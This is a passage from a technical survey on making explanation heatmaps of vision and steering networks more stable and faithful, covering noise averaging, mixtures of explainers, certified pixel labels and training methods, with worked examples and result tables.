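Their faithfulness results depended on how they replaced pixels. They measured infidelity, the error in a map's predictions of how the output changes, so lower scores are better. When they replaced pixels with blurred values, SmoothGrad scored better than Integrated Gradients on all five networks, with 2.92 against 3.37 on ResNet18, for example. When they used zeros instead on the same network, Integrated Gradients scored better, with 3.14 against 3.61. This may help explain SmoothGrad's low faithfulness score in Kiourti and colleagues' tests. Neither ranking shows which method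 is more faithful in general.

Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. Half of the noisy copies of a pure white pixel are brighter than white, and the network never saw such values in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the resulting error "inherent noise" and puts its share of a SmoothGrad map at up to 12.6%. In a driving comparison, this error could differ between the camera image and the rendered one if, say, only the camera overexposes the sky.

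Other methods smooth the network itself. NoiseGrad adds noise to the weights, and FusionGrad adds it to both the weights and the image. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) covers both methods and develops a theory of why added noise reduces noise in the map. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids repeated sampling by using a formula to soften the network's on-off decisions. These methods suit DFF less well because DFF is meant to test one frozen model, and their maps describe altered versions of it.

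### Averaging over explainers

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, rescale the maps from several explainers to the same total and average them. Their argument assumes that a single true map exists. The squared errors then satisfy

average error of the explainers = error of the averaged map + average squared distance of the explainers from the averaged map

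Because the last term cannot be negative, the averaged map's squared error is at most the average of the explainers' squared errors. It may still be larger than the best explainer's. If two explainers give errors of 0.1 and 0.5 for one feature, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged map has an error of 0.3 and a squared error of 0.09, nine times that of the better explainer.

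A similar limit applies to stability. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of a weighted mixture is at most the weighted average of the explainers' sensitivities. This doesn't support their further claim that the mixture is no more sensitive than any of its components. An equal mixture of explainers with sensitivities of 0.2 and 1.0 could have a sensitivity of up to 0.6.

Rieger and Hansen tested their averaged map against an attacker who knew how it worked. The map combined plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network. The attacker altered each of 100 photographs to make its map resemble that of another image. The attack raised the averaged map's correlation with the target map by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single explainers. Its overlap with the target map in the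 top 10% of pixels rose by 0.24, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 for single explainers.

The averaged map's advantage almost disappeared on mean squared error, the measure DFF uses. The attack brought the averaged map closer to its target by 0.89 × 10⁻⁹ and the plain gradient map by 0.92 × 10⁻⁹. Rieger and Hansen say that squared error matched visible changes poorly, perhaps because of outliers. The attacks on the averaged map also changed the images less than the other attacks did. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that these attacks were less thorough.

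Decker and colleagues choose the mixture's weights separately for each image. They use 50 random alterations of the image to find the non-negative weights that minimise either sensitivity or infidelity, then test those weights on 200 new alterations. The table shows average sensitivity, with lower values meaning steadier explanations.

| Network | SmoothGrad | Steadiest single explainer | Equal weights | Weights chosen for stability |
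|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.784 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.622 | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.779 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.858 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 |

The equal-weight average was less stable than the best individual explainer on four of the five networks. In the infidelity tests, which used a partly different set of networks and explainers, it was worse than the best individual explainer on all five networks, though sometimes only slightly. An average with weights chosen for the purpose beat every individual explainer on both measures.

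Weighting explainers by stability has a drawback for model testing, because it may give a large weight to an explainer that partly ignores the model. The most stable explainer on VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet18 was Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the explainers would carry over to the mixture, and they offer a version that optimises stability and infidelity together.

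Choosing weights separately for each image can also create a false difference in a paired comparison. Suppose one explainer gives (1, 0) on both the real and the synthetic image, and another gives (0, 1) on both. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the real image and 0.3 and 0.7 on the synthetic one, the mixed maps are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Their distance is 0.25, although each explainer gave the same map for both images. In the experiments, the weights often varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 between images. A tester should therefore use the same set of weights for both images.

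### When an averaged explanation has a clear meaning

The argument for averaging explainers comes from statistics, where several noisy instruments measure one quantity. It applies to two deletion methods that fill the gap with equally plausible road, if the tester wants to know the effect of removing the object and not of the particular fill. It also applies to Integrated Gradients averaged over several baselines. Even if the individual maps differ a lot, their average is a well-defined quantity, each region's contribution relative to a typical baseline.

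A gradient and an Integrated Gradients score measure different quantities. For the function F = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5x₂ at (2, 1), the gradient map is (0, 0.5) and the Integrated Gradients map from a zero baseline is (1, 0.5). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which makes the inputs appear equally important. This is wrong on both measures, because a small change to x₁ has no effect, and raising x₁ from zero contributed twice as much as raising x₂.

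The average also depends on the units. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every gradient by 255 but leaves the Integrated Gradients scores unchanged, so the average of the two maps changes. Rescaling each map to a total of 1 removes this dependence, but it also removes any difference in overall strength between the real and synthetic maps, which is part of what DFF measures.

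Mixed averages can also hide how concentrated the evidence is. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of averaging (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which yields (−0.5, 0.5). The average spreads its weight evenly over two features, although each original map puts all its weight on one.

For steering, DFF's counterfactual distances and the gradient distances barely agree on which pairs are far apart. Averaging the two kinds of map would produce one number that hides this disagreement. Reporting both distances, and stating what each measures, is more informative. Decker and colleagues leave combining attribution maps with counterfactual explanations to future work.

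### Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference that would change the tester's decision. Let N₁ be the noise floor for single runs, estimated from repeated maps of both images, and let Δ be the smallest true distance that matters. Averaging K independent runs per image lowers the floor to N₁/K. If the tester accepts a floor of at most a fraction f of Δ, then

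K ≥ N₁ / (fΔ)

The planted-patch experiment offers a starting point for Δ. The copy of the steering model that relied on the patch was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ further from the original than the copy that relied on the road. If N₁ is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, an illustrative value, and f is 0.1, detecting a change of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ takes 5 runs per image, and detecting one a quarter as large takes 20.

With a floor of one tenth of Δ, the measured value of a true distance Δ would still vary by about 4% between repetitions if errors in the 256 cells were independent. If the errors were so correlated that the grid behaved like ten independent cells, it would vary by about 20%, and the tester may then want a smaller f.

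The same rule applies to SmoothGrad, with n in place of K. In the lane-line example, with noise of 0.1 and independent samples, lowering the floor to one tenth of the true distance takes about 14 samples when the gap is 0.1 and about 1,600 when it is 0.01. The usual 50 samples are enough for a clear picture, but not for measuring a very small distance.

Averaging over repeated runs of DFF takes a modest amount of computing time. Safaei and colleagues report 50 minutes for the whole November comparison, so five runs per image would take a little over four hours. Comparing a single simulator on 96 pairs would take less than an hour.

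The formula assumes independent runs, which the tester can partly check by computing DFF with different values of K. If D₁ is the average distance from single runs and D₅ the average distance from five-run maps, the distance with unlimited runs should be about (5D₅ − D₁)/4. With D₁ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and D₅ = 1.36 × 10⁻⁴, that gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The distance for a third value of K should fall on the same curve as D₁ and D₅. The remaining 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ may come from a real change in evidence or from errors that all the runs share, and further averaging cannot separate the two. Changing the number of search steps, or repeating the planted-evidence test with averaged maps, would be a better use of computing time than more averaging.

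A tester with many pairs could run the explainer once on every image, then do extra runs only for pairs close to the threshold. The final distance for those pairs should come only from the new runs. Pairs that appear far apart in the first run will tend to include those where noise raised the distance, and reusing that run would carry the error into the average.

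## Explainers with stability guarantees

Averaging makes a map steadier but doesn't limit how much it can change. Some explainers come with a certificate, which is a proof of such a limit. These proofs cover different things, from the label of a single pixel to the model's prediction when most of the image is hidden. They also hold only for changes to the image that are far smaller than the difference between a photograph and its simulated copy.

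### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, adapt a technique that researchers first used to protect classifiers from adversarial attacks. It needs only the finished maps, so it works with any explainer. With the paper's default settings, the steps are:

1. Make the map binary by labelling the highest-scoring K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
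2. Make 100 copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15 to each, and compute a binary map for every copy.
3. Count each copy's label for a pixel as one vote.
4. Test whether the more common label has a true probability above τ = 0.75, with an error probability of at most 0.001. If the test fails, abstain, which means leaving the pixel without a label.
5. Assign the remaining pixels the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

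With the default settings, R = 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the values in the image.

To see why the label holds, let p be the probability that a noisy copy labels the pixel important. Changing the image by δ shifts all the noisy copies by δ. Whatever the explainer does, the new probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

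which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since p is above τ, the majority label cannot change within R. Anani and colleagues state the result as the label staying the same. Strictly, the argument only excludes a flip to the opposite label. The probability could still drop below τ, and a new run on the altered image would then abstain.

The lane-line function max(x₁, x₂) shows how the certified radius compares with the true distance to a flip. We set σ to 0.1 and label the line with the higher gradient score "important".

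| Gap between the lines | Probability that the stronger line is important | Likely result with 100 copies | Certified radius | Smallest change that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | Abstain | – | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | Abstain | – | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | Certify | 0.067 | 0.21 |

With a gap of 0.1, the true probability is just above 0.75, but even a pixel tested on its own needs at least 89 of the 100 votes to pass. With a gap of 0.3, the certificate is valid but covers only a third of the distance over which the label would hold.

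The number of copies also limits how strict the test can be. Anani and colleagues found no certified pixels for any explainer at τ = 0.95, but 100 copies are too few to certify any pixel at that threshold. A pixel with a true probability of 0.95 gets 100 identical votes about 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted error of 0.1%.

### Results for twelve explainers

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on 100 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers (four convolutional networks and one transformer). They reported radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. Larger radii required more noise, so most explainers had fewer certified pixels.

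When the explainers scored input pixels directly, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had almost none. The explainers generally did better when they scored positions in the network's last spatial layer and enlarged the coarse result to fit the image.

The share of certified pixels can be misleading because it includes those labelled unimportant. Suppose an explainer returned a random ranking for every noisy copy. Each pixel would land in the top 5% in about 5 of the 100 copies, so with K = 5%, much of the image would be certified "unimportant" even though the maps contained no information. With K = 50%, the same explainer would have almost no certified pixels. Pixels certified "important" are better evidence of a stable explanation.

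The paper also has a clear example of stable maps that are not faithful. The researchers arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and measured how many of the certified important pixels fell on the photograph of the class being explained. With K = 10%, RISE, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion were nearly perfect on this test. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, computed at the last layer, had the highest certification rates on convolutional networks but did no better than chance. Their maps were almost constant grid patterns that hardly changed with the input.

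A deletion test did not detect this failure. Removing the pixels certified for these two explainers sharply lowered the classifier's confidence, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues suggest that deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupted the classifier without removing the relevant evidence.

### Guarantees about rankings and predictions

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, had earlier certified the overlap between two maps. Their version of SmoothGrad sets the largest gradients in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. If h[i] is the i-th largest average score and

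Φ(Φ⁻¹(h[i]) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h[2K − i]

then at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K after any change to the image of size up to ρ. For K = 100 and i = 60, the 60th score has to exceed the 140th by a sufficient margin. If fewer than 60 pixels stayed, at least 41 new ones would have to enter the top 100, and at least one of those must have started in 141st place or lower. The certificate gives the number of pixels that stay but does not identify them.

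The formula assumes unlimited noisy copies. With the usual 50, sampling error alone would require a gap of 0.79 between the two scores, on a 0-to-1 scale. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies. Even with that many, ordinary SmoothGrad had almost no certified overlap. In a variant that kept some continuous scores, capping the top 1% restored most of the guarantee, which suggests that a few extreme pixels had compressed the other scores into a narrow range. The main ImageNet results use ρ = 0.03.

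The next two guarantees concern the model's prediction instead of the map. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, treat an explanation as a set of image patches and hide everything else. The explanation is stable if revealing a few more patches does not change the predicted class. To prove this, they replace the classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the original's outputs over images where each patch survives with probability λ. Revealing one more patch can then change a class probability by at most λ, so the prediction holds for up to

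r = (g_A − g_B) / (2λ)

extra patches, where g_A and g_B are the two highest class probabilities. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, λ = 1/4 gives r = 1.6, which guarantees one patch. Lowering λ to 1/8 guarantees three, but the classifier then sees only an eighth of the patches at a time. In the experiments, accuracy fell as λ fell, especially for a convolutional network. A similar formula covers removing unselected patches from the full image.

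Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that such guarantees are often too conservative and apply to the smoothed model, not the original. They instead estimate a stability rate, the probability that the original model's prediction survives when a random set of up to r patches is revealed. To get within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ, they need

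N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random sets. An error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738, regardless of the size of the image or model. In one example, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more changed the prediction to "coral reef". On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods.

A high stability rate still allows rare exceptions. If 299 random sets all preserve the prediction, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of sets would change it. Jin and colleagues describe such a result as certifying "hard" stability, but it does not rule out a set that changes the prediction.

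Neither approach transfers directly to DFF. Multiplicative smoothing replaces the frozen model that the tester wants to evaluate. Both methods check that the predicted class stays the same, so a steering angle would need a tolerance instead. They also test whether the selected patches are enough to preserve the prediction, and the regions marked by a counterfactual map may not be enough.

### Adding prior knowledge to LIME

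Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, address LIME's variation between runs, which comes from its random choice of altered copies of the input. Their method combines the fitted scores with a prior estimate, which can come from another explainer or from explanations of similar inputs. For a single numerical feature, the prior gets the weight

λ / (λ + αwn)

where n is the number of altered copies, w is the weight of each copy and α is the precision of the linear fit. Here λ is the strength of the prior, expressed as a number of earlier observations. With λ/α = 200, w = 1 and n = 100, the prior contributes two thirds of the final score.

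The prior does not change between runs, so repeated explanations agree more closely. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with 200 repeated explanations per setting, and also found that the explanations were less sensitive to the width of the neighbourhood that LIME samples. Using Grad-CAM maps as the prior gave better faithfulness scores than LIME or Grad-CAM alone when the number of altered copies was moderate. But there is no proven limit on how much a map can change, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

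This steadiness may not help a paired comparison. If the tester uses the same prior for the real and synthetic images, the prior cancels out of the distance, as the shared edges did for the edge-tracing explainer. A prior weight of two thirds shrinks the contributions of both the noise and the true difference to a ninth, so they are no easier to tell apart. If each image gets its own prior from Grad-CAM, the distance partly measures the change in the Grad-CAM maps.

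| Method | What the result covers | Changes considered | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | Majority label of each certified pixel | Any change smaller than R | Worst case, with a small chance of sampling error |
| Levine and colleagues | Number of pixels that stay in the top K | Any change up to ρ | Worst case, with a small chance of sampling error |
| Xue and colleagues | Predicted class of a smoothed model | Revealing or removing up to r patches | Worst case |
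| Jin and colleagues | Predicted class of the original model | Revealing up to r random patches | Estimated probability |
| Zhao and colleagues | Scores from LIME | Repeated runs and neighbourhood widths | Experiments only |

### The certified radius against the real–synthetic gap

A YOLOP input of 640 by 384 pixels in three colours has 737,280 values between 0 and 1. If a photograph and its simulated copy have a root-mean-square difference of 0.1, about 25 brightness levels out of 255, the distance between them is

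0.1 × √737,280 ≈ 86

The largest radius that Anani and colleagues report is 0.22, presumably on the same brightness scale, so the gap is about 390 times too large. For the smaller steering network, the gap is about 20, or 90 times the largest radius. Even rounding a YOLOP image to 256 brightness levels moves it by about 1.

A difference of 0.1 is probably not too large. Safaei and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise score of 16.73 decibels for their baseline generator, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.15. This is only a rough guide, because the score measures the generated image against the Virtual KITTI render it was meant to match, not against the photograph.

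Better settings would not raise the certified radius enough. At τ = 0.75, certifying a radius of 86 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 127, on a scale where white is 1. Using more copies would help very little, since even 100,000 identical votes would certify a radius of only about 0.57 at the default noise level. Xue and colleagues' guarantee can cover much larger changes, since blacking out a single mid-grey patch of 28 by 28 pixels moves an image by about 24. But it covers only hiding or revealing patches, not altering their texture or lighting.

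The map could stay the same even without a certificate, because a certified radius covers the worst possible change. The default noise moves a YOLOP image by about 129, further than the assumed gap of 86, and a certified pixel keeps its label in at least three quarters of the noisy copies. This is weak evidence about rendering differences, which may not average out over a region as pixel noise does.

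### Using certificates on a pair of images

A certificate can still rule out small perturbations as the cause of a difference between two maps. Suppose a grid cell is certified "important" on the real image and "unimportant" on the synthetic one. No change smaller than R to either image would flip the cell's majority label, so changes of that size do not explain the difference. This is an inference from the theorem, since Anani and colleagues certify only single images. If every noisy copy also uses a new random seed, the votes reflect the explainer's own randomness as well.

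The difference could still come from a misaligned object, a large but harmless change in texture, or an unfaithful explainer. It could also come from the fixed quota of important cells. Suppose the real map of two sky cells and two road cells is (0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.03), and only the top cell counts as important. If a rendering flaw raises the first sky cell to 0.06, the first road cell no longer counts as important, even though its score is still 0.05.

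Testers need to report abstentions separately. If 20 of the 256 cells have opposite certified labels, 96 have matching ones and 140 lack a certified label on at least one image, the tester has found 20 stable differences but knows little about those 140 cells, which are most of the grid. A low count of opposite labels is not evidence of agreement when there are many abstentions.

Binary labels also discard the strength of the map, which removes the effect of a search that overshot but hides any real change in the model's sensitivity.

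Certifying the continuous scores would keep this information, but the limits are too loose. The formula for p also holds for an average score between 0 and 1. If a cell's average score over noisy copies is 0.02 and σ is 0.15, a change of size 0.10 could move that average anywhere between about 0.003 and 0.083. The largest squared difference in that range is about 16 times the baseline generator's mean steering DFF.

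The amount of computation depends on the explainer. For DFF, certifying one image with 100 noisy copies takes nearly two minutes per model, and the whole November comparison would take about three and a half days. RISE used 6,000 masks per map in Anani and colleagues' tests, so 100 noisy copies of an image would require 600,000 runs of the model. The tester should also check that the driving model still gives a similar output on the noisy copies, because otherwise the votes combine explanations of different decisions.

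For simulation testing, a probability may be more useful than a worst-case radius. A tester could render many harmless variations of a scene, with different textures and lighting, and record how often each cell counts as important. According to the sampling formula that Jin and colleagues use, about 460 independent variations would be enough to estimate this frequency to within 0.1 for all 256 cells at once, with 95% confidence. Computing the maps would take less than eight minutes per model. The changes could be any size, but the result would apply only to the kinds of variation the tester rendered.

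## Training models whose maps are steadier

A developer who controls the training can make explanation maps steadier by changing the model itself, but a tester who has to evaluate a frozen model cannot. Retraining a steering network produces a new network that may use different shortcuts, so a low DFF for the new network is not evidence about the old one. Retraining suits a model still in development, provided the developer freezes the new version and repeats the whole comparison on it.

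Training a model to have steadier maps has the advantage of leaving the explainer unchanged. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) points out that Integrated Gradients keeps properties such as completeness however the developer trained the model. But nearly all the evidence concerns image classifiers and gradient-based maps, so extending it to steering angles and counterfactual searches is an inference.

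### Adversarial training and gradient penalties

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the nearby version that the current model handles worst. It looks for weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], over all δ that change no pixel value by more than ε

where L is the training loss for image x with correct answer y. For a steering network, L would be the error in the angle. The search for the worst δ needs extra passes through the network for every image, so training takes longer.

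The objective has no term for maps, but training on it changes them. For small ε, the worst δ raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so the training favours networks in which that sum is small. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.41, so the training favours the first. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, using a close variant of adversarial training. The proof applies in the limit of infinite data, infinite width and vanishing ε.

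Experiments on much deeper networks agree with the theory. Adversarial training made gradient maps sparser on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on ImageNet, except when the training used changes limited in Euclidean length. A map's sparsity therefore depends partly on which kind of attack the developer chose to train against. The map may describe the retrained network correctly, but its sparsity does not show that the network relies on better evidence.

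A developer can also penalise the gradient directly. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* to study why robust networks have maps that look more like the image. They added λ‖∇L‖² to the loss, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and varied λ to get networks of different robustness. For a linear classifier that takes the sign of z·x, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |x·z|/‖z‖. This distance also measures how well the image lines up with its gradient map z, so robustness and alignment are equal in this case.

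For deep networks, the relationship held only on average. Median alignment rose with median robustness across the ImageNet networks, but within a single network, the images with the highest robustness did not have visibly better-aligned maps. Etmann and colleagues also warn against treating alignment as interpretability. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, a map may correctly mark a black area because the absence of a stroke there matters, but black pixels add nothing to x·z.

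### Penalising changes in the map

Other methods include the explanation in the training objective. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, propose minimising

E[ ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ ], over all x′ within ε of x

The first term, ℓ, is the ordinary loss, which keeps the predictions accurate. IG(x, x′) applies Integrated Gradients to the loss along the line from x to x′ and divides the change in loss among the pixels. The norm adds up the absolute sizes of these contributions, and the maximum is the largest such sum over nearby images x′. The developer sets λ according to how much accuracy they will give up for a smaller penalty.

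Adding the contributions with their signs and setting λ to 1 would turn this into ordinary adversarial training. By completeness, the contributions sum to the change in loss, so the objective becomes the loss at the worst x′. The signs matter when contributions cancel. Suppose the loss were the lane-line function max(x₁, x₂), and x moved from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). The contributions would be −0.005 and +0.005. Their sum is zero, so adversarial training would not penalize this move, but the sum of their sizes is 0.01.

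Even so, 0.01 is a small penalty for a gradient map that flips completely. The objective measures how much the pixels contribute to a change in loss, not the distance between two finished maps. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the gradient map would never change, but the penalty would be positive.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets, including traffic signs and flowers. They attacked the Integrated Gradients maps of correctly classified images and measured how many of the top 100 pixels for signs, or the top 1,000 for flowers, stayed in that group.

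| Training | Accuracy, signs | Overlap, signs | Accuracy, flowers | Overlap, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.6% | 54.2% | 86.8% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 97.6% | 68.9% | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Attribution penalty | 97.0% | 74.8% | 85.3% | 64.7% |

Adversarial training alone achieved most of the improvement. This version had a slightly lower rank correlation than adversarial training on the flowers (0.759 against 0.778) and on a set of clothing images, although Chen and colleagues say that their methods consistently beat adversarial training on the steadiness of maps. The penalty was hard to minimise. On handwritten digits it was still between 10 and 20 at the end of training, when the ordinary loss was about 1. They suspect that the second derivatives the method requires are the cause, and report that training became very unstable in deeper networks.

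Later penalties compare the maps themselves. Levine and colleagues penalise differences between the gradient maps of an image and an attacked copy, and report much steadier maps with little effect on accuracy. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) uses one minus the cosine similarity of two Integrated Gradients maps as its penalty. This penalty ignores the overall strength of the maps, so it would not affect the part of a DFF value that comes from a change in strength.

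### Softplus in place of ReLU

Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, is (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx)). *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that its second derivative is at most β/4, so a smaller β lowers the limit on the network's curvature. The developer can train with softplus from the start, which gives a new model, or replace ReLU with it after training.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed keeping the original ReLU network for the output and computing the map from a copy that has the same weights but uses softplus instead of ReLU. When they lowered softplus's β parameter on attacked images, the maps returned to their original appearance. The results were comparable to SmoothGrad's and took much less computation. They prove that, for a one-layer network, replacing ReLU with softplus is equivalent to applying SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and a particular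 kind of noise.

Replacing ReLU with softplus in a copy of the model is the only method here that a tester can apply to a frozen model, but the resulting map describes the copy. The copy can behave very differently from the original. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 classifier with softplus at β = 1, its accuracy on a ten-class dataset fell from 77% to 10%, the level of chance. A tester should therefore run the copy on both images of each pair and raise β until its steering angles match the original's. A high enough β will always make them match, but it also brings back the sharp bends that softplus was meant to remove.

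### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues add a small block to the network itself. It blurs each feature map A with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter G, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result back to the original:

A + Conv(G(A))

The blur dampens rapid pixel-to-pixel changes in the early layers, while the unblurred A preserves detail. The block comes after the first stage of the network and is combined with adversarial training.

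They compared three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sparsity is the Gini index of the gradient map, which is 0 if all pixels score equally and near 1 if one pixel has the entire score. Output-side instability, as mentioned earlier, is map movement divided by the change in the raw outputs.

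| Gradient maps | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output-side instability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
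| Output-side instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output-side instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Under random noise, the smoothed networks' maps kept their structure best, followed by those of the adversarially trained networks. On the output-side score, the smoothed networks did better than the adversarially trained ones, but the ordinary networks did best on all three datasets. The ordinary networks also did best with Integrated Gradients in the main results, although another table in the paper gives the smoothed CIFAR-10 network a lower value that would put it ahead.

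On ImageNette, the smoothed network made about nine times as many errors as the ordinary one, and it still classified only 13.5% of attacked images correctly. Few developers of a driving model would accept this loss of accuracy for a steadier heatmap, though a smaller ε might reduce the loss.

The best filter varied with the explainer. With a median filter instead of a Gaussian one, gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST did better than the ordinary network's (10.01), but Integrated Gradients did worse than with adversarial training alone (11.94 against 9.19). A developer would have to choose the filter to suit the explainer used in the later comparison.

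### Large learning rates

Mehrpanah and colleagues get steadier maps from ordinary training by raising the learning rate, which scales each training step. A single weight w with loss cw²/2 shows why this might work. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c the curvature, so training settles only if c is below 2/η. That limit is 400 at η = 0.005 and 4 at η = 0.5.

That limit concerns curvature with respect to the weights, while a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. The proof uses an earlier bound to connect the two. It assumes that training is nearly finished and that a certain signal-to-noise ratio in the layers does not fall as η rises. The result is a trend in expectation, so an individual network may not follow it.

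They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNette with seven methods. To measure sensitivity, they scaled each map to length 1 and searched for the nearby image whose map was furthest from the original image's map, with a small penalty for changing the outputs. A value of 0 means the search found no change, and the maximum is about 2.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
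|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation, before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

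Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. The gradient penalty did about as well as the large learning rate but took roughly four times as long to train. The transformer needed a smaller learning rate in its final layer to keep training stable.

However, the ordinary networks were a weak baseline. The ordinary ResNet-50 here, trained at a hundredth of the large learning rate, reached 77% accuracy, while Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller network, reached 96.3% on the same dataset. A developer who has tuned the learning rate for accuracy may already have most of this benefit.

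The results were also less consistent on other data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.35 to 0.24, but the gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. For Integrated Gradients on the same network, the large learning rate did not help: sensitivity was 0.14 with it and 0.11 without it.

Large learning rates often worsened maps made from a transformer's attention weights by concentrating the attention on fewer parts of the image. On ImageNette, the sensitivity of one map that combines the attention of all layers rose from 0.12 to 0.35. When an unnormalised kind of attention replaced the usual softmax attention, large learning rates improved most attention maps, but a developer who makes this change cannot reuse pretrained weights.

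### Whether steadier maps are better explanations

The ResNet-50 with softplus swapped in after training had the steadiest maps of all but could no longer classify images. Even when a model works, steady maps don't show that it relies on sensible features. If a steering network relied entirely on a bright patch in the corner of every frame, small changes to the image would hardly affect its map. Chen and colleagues suggest that training for steady attributions may help remove such shortcuts, but they did not test this, and the penalty would probably not remove a shortcut that small pixel changes don't disrupt.

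Training for steadier maps has had mixed effects on measured faithfulness. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels, filled the gaps with plausible values and counted a larger drop in performance as greater faithfulness. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 with adversarial training, with or without smoothing. For gradient maps on ImageNette, it rose from 0.13 to 0.19, but only with smoothing. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training and to 0.28 with smoothing. These scores compare different networks, so a higher score may mean that removing pixels disrupts the retrained network more easily, rather than that its map is more accurate. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared their methods on steadiness, accuracy, compute and the number of settings to tune, but not on faithfulness.

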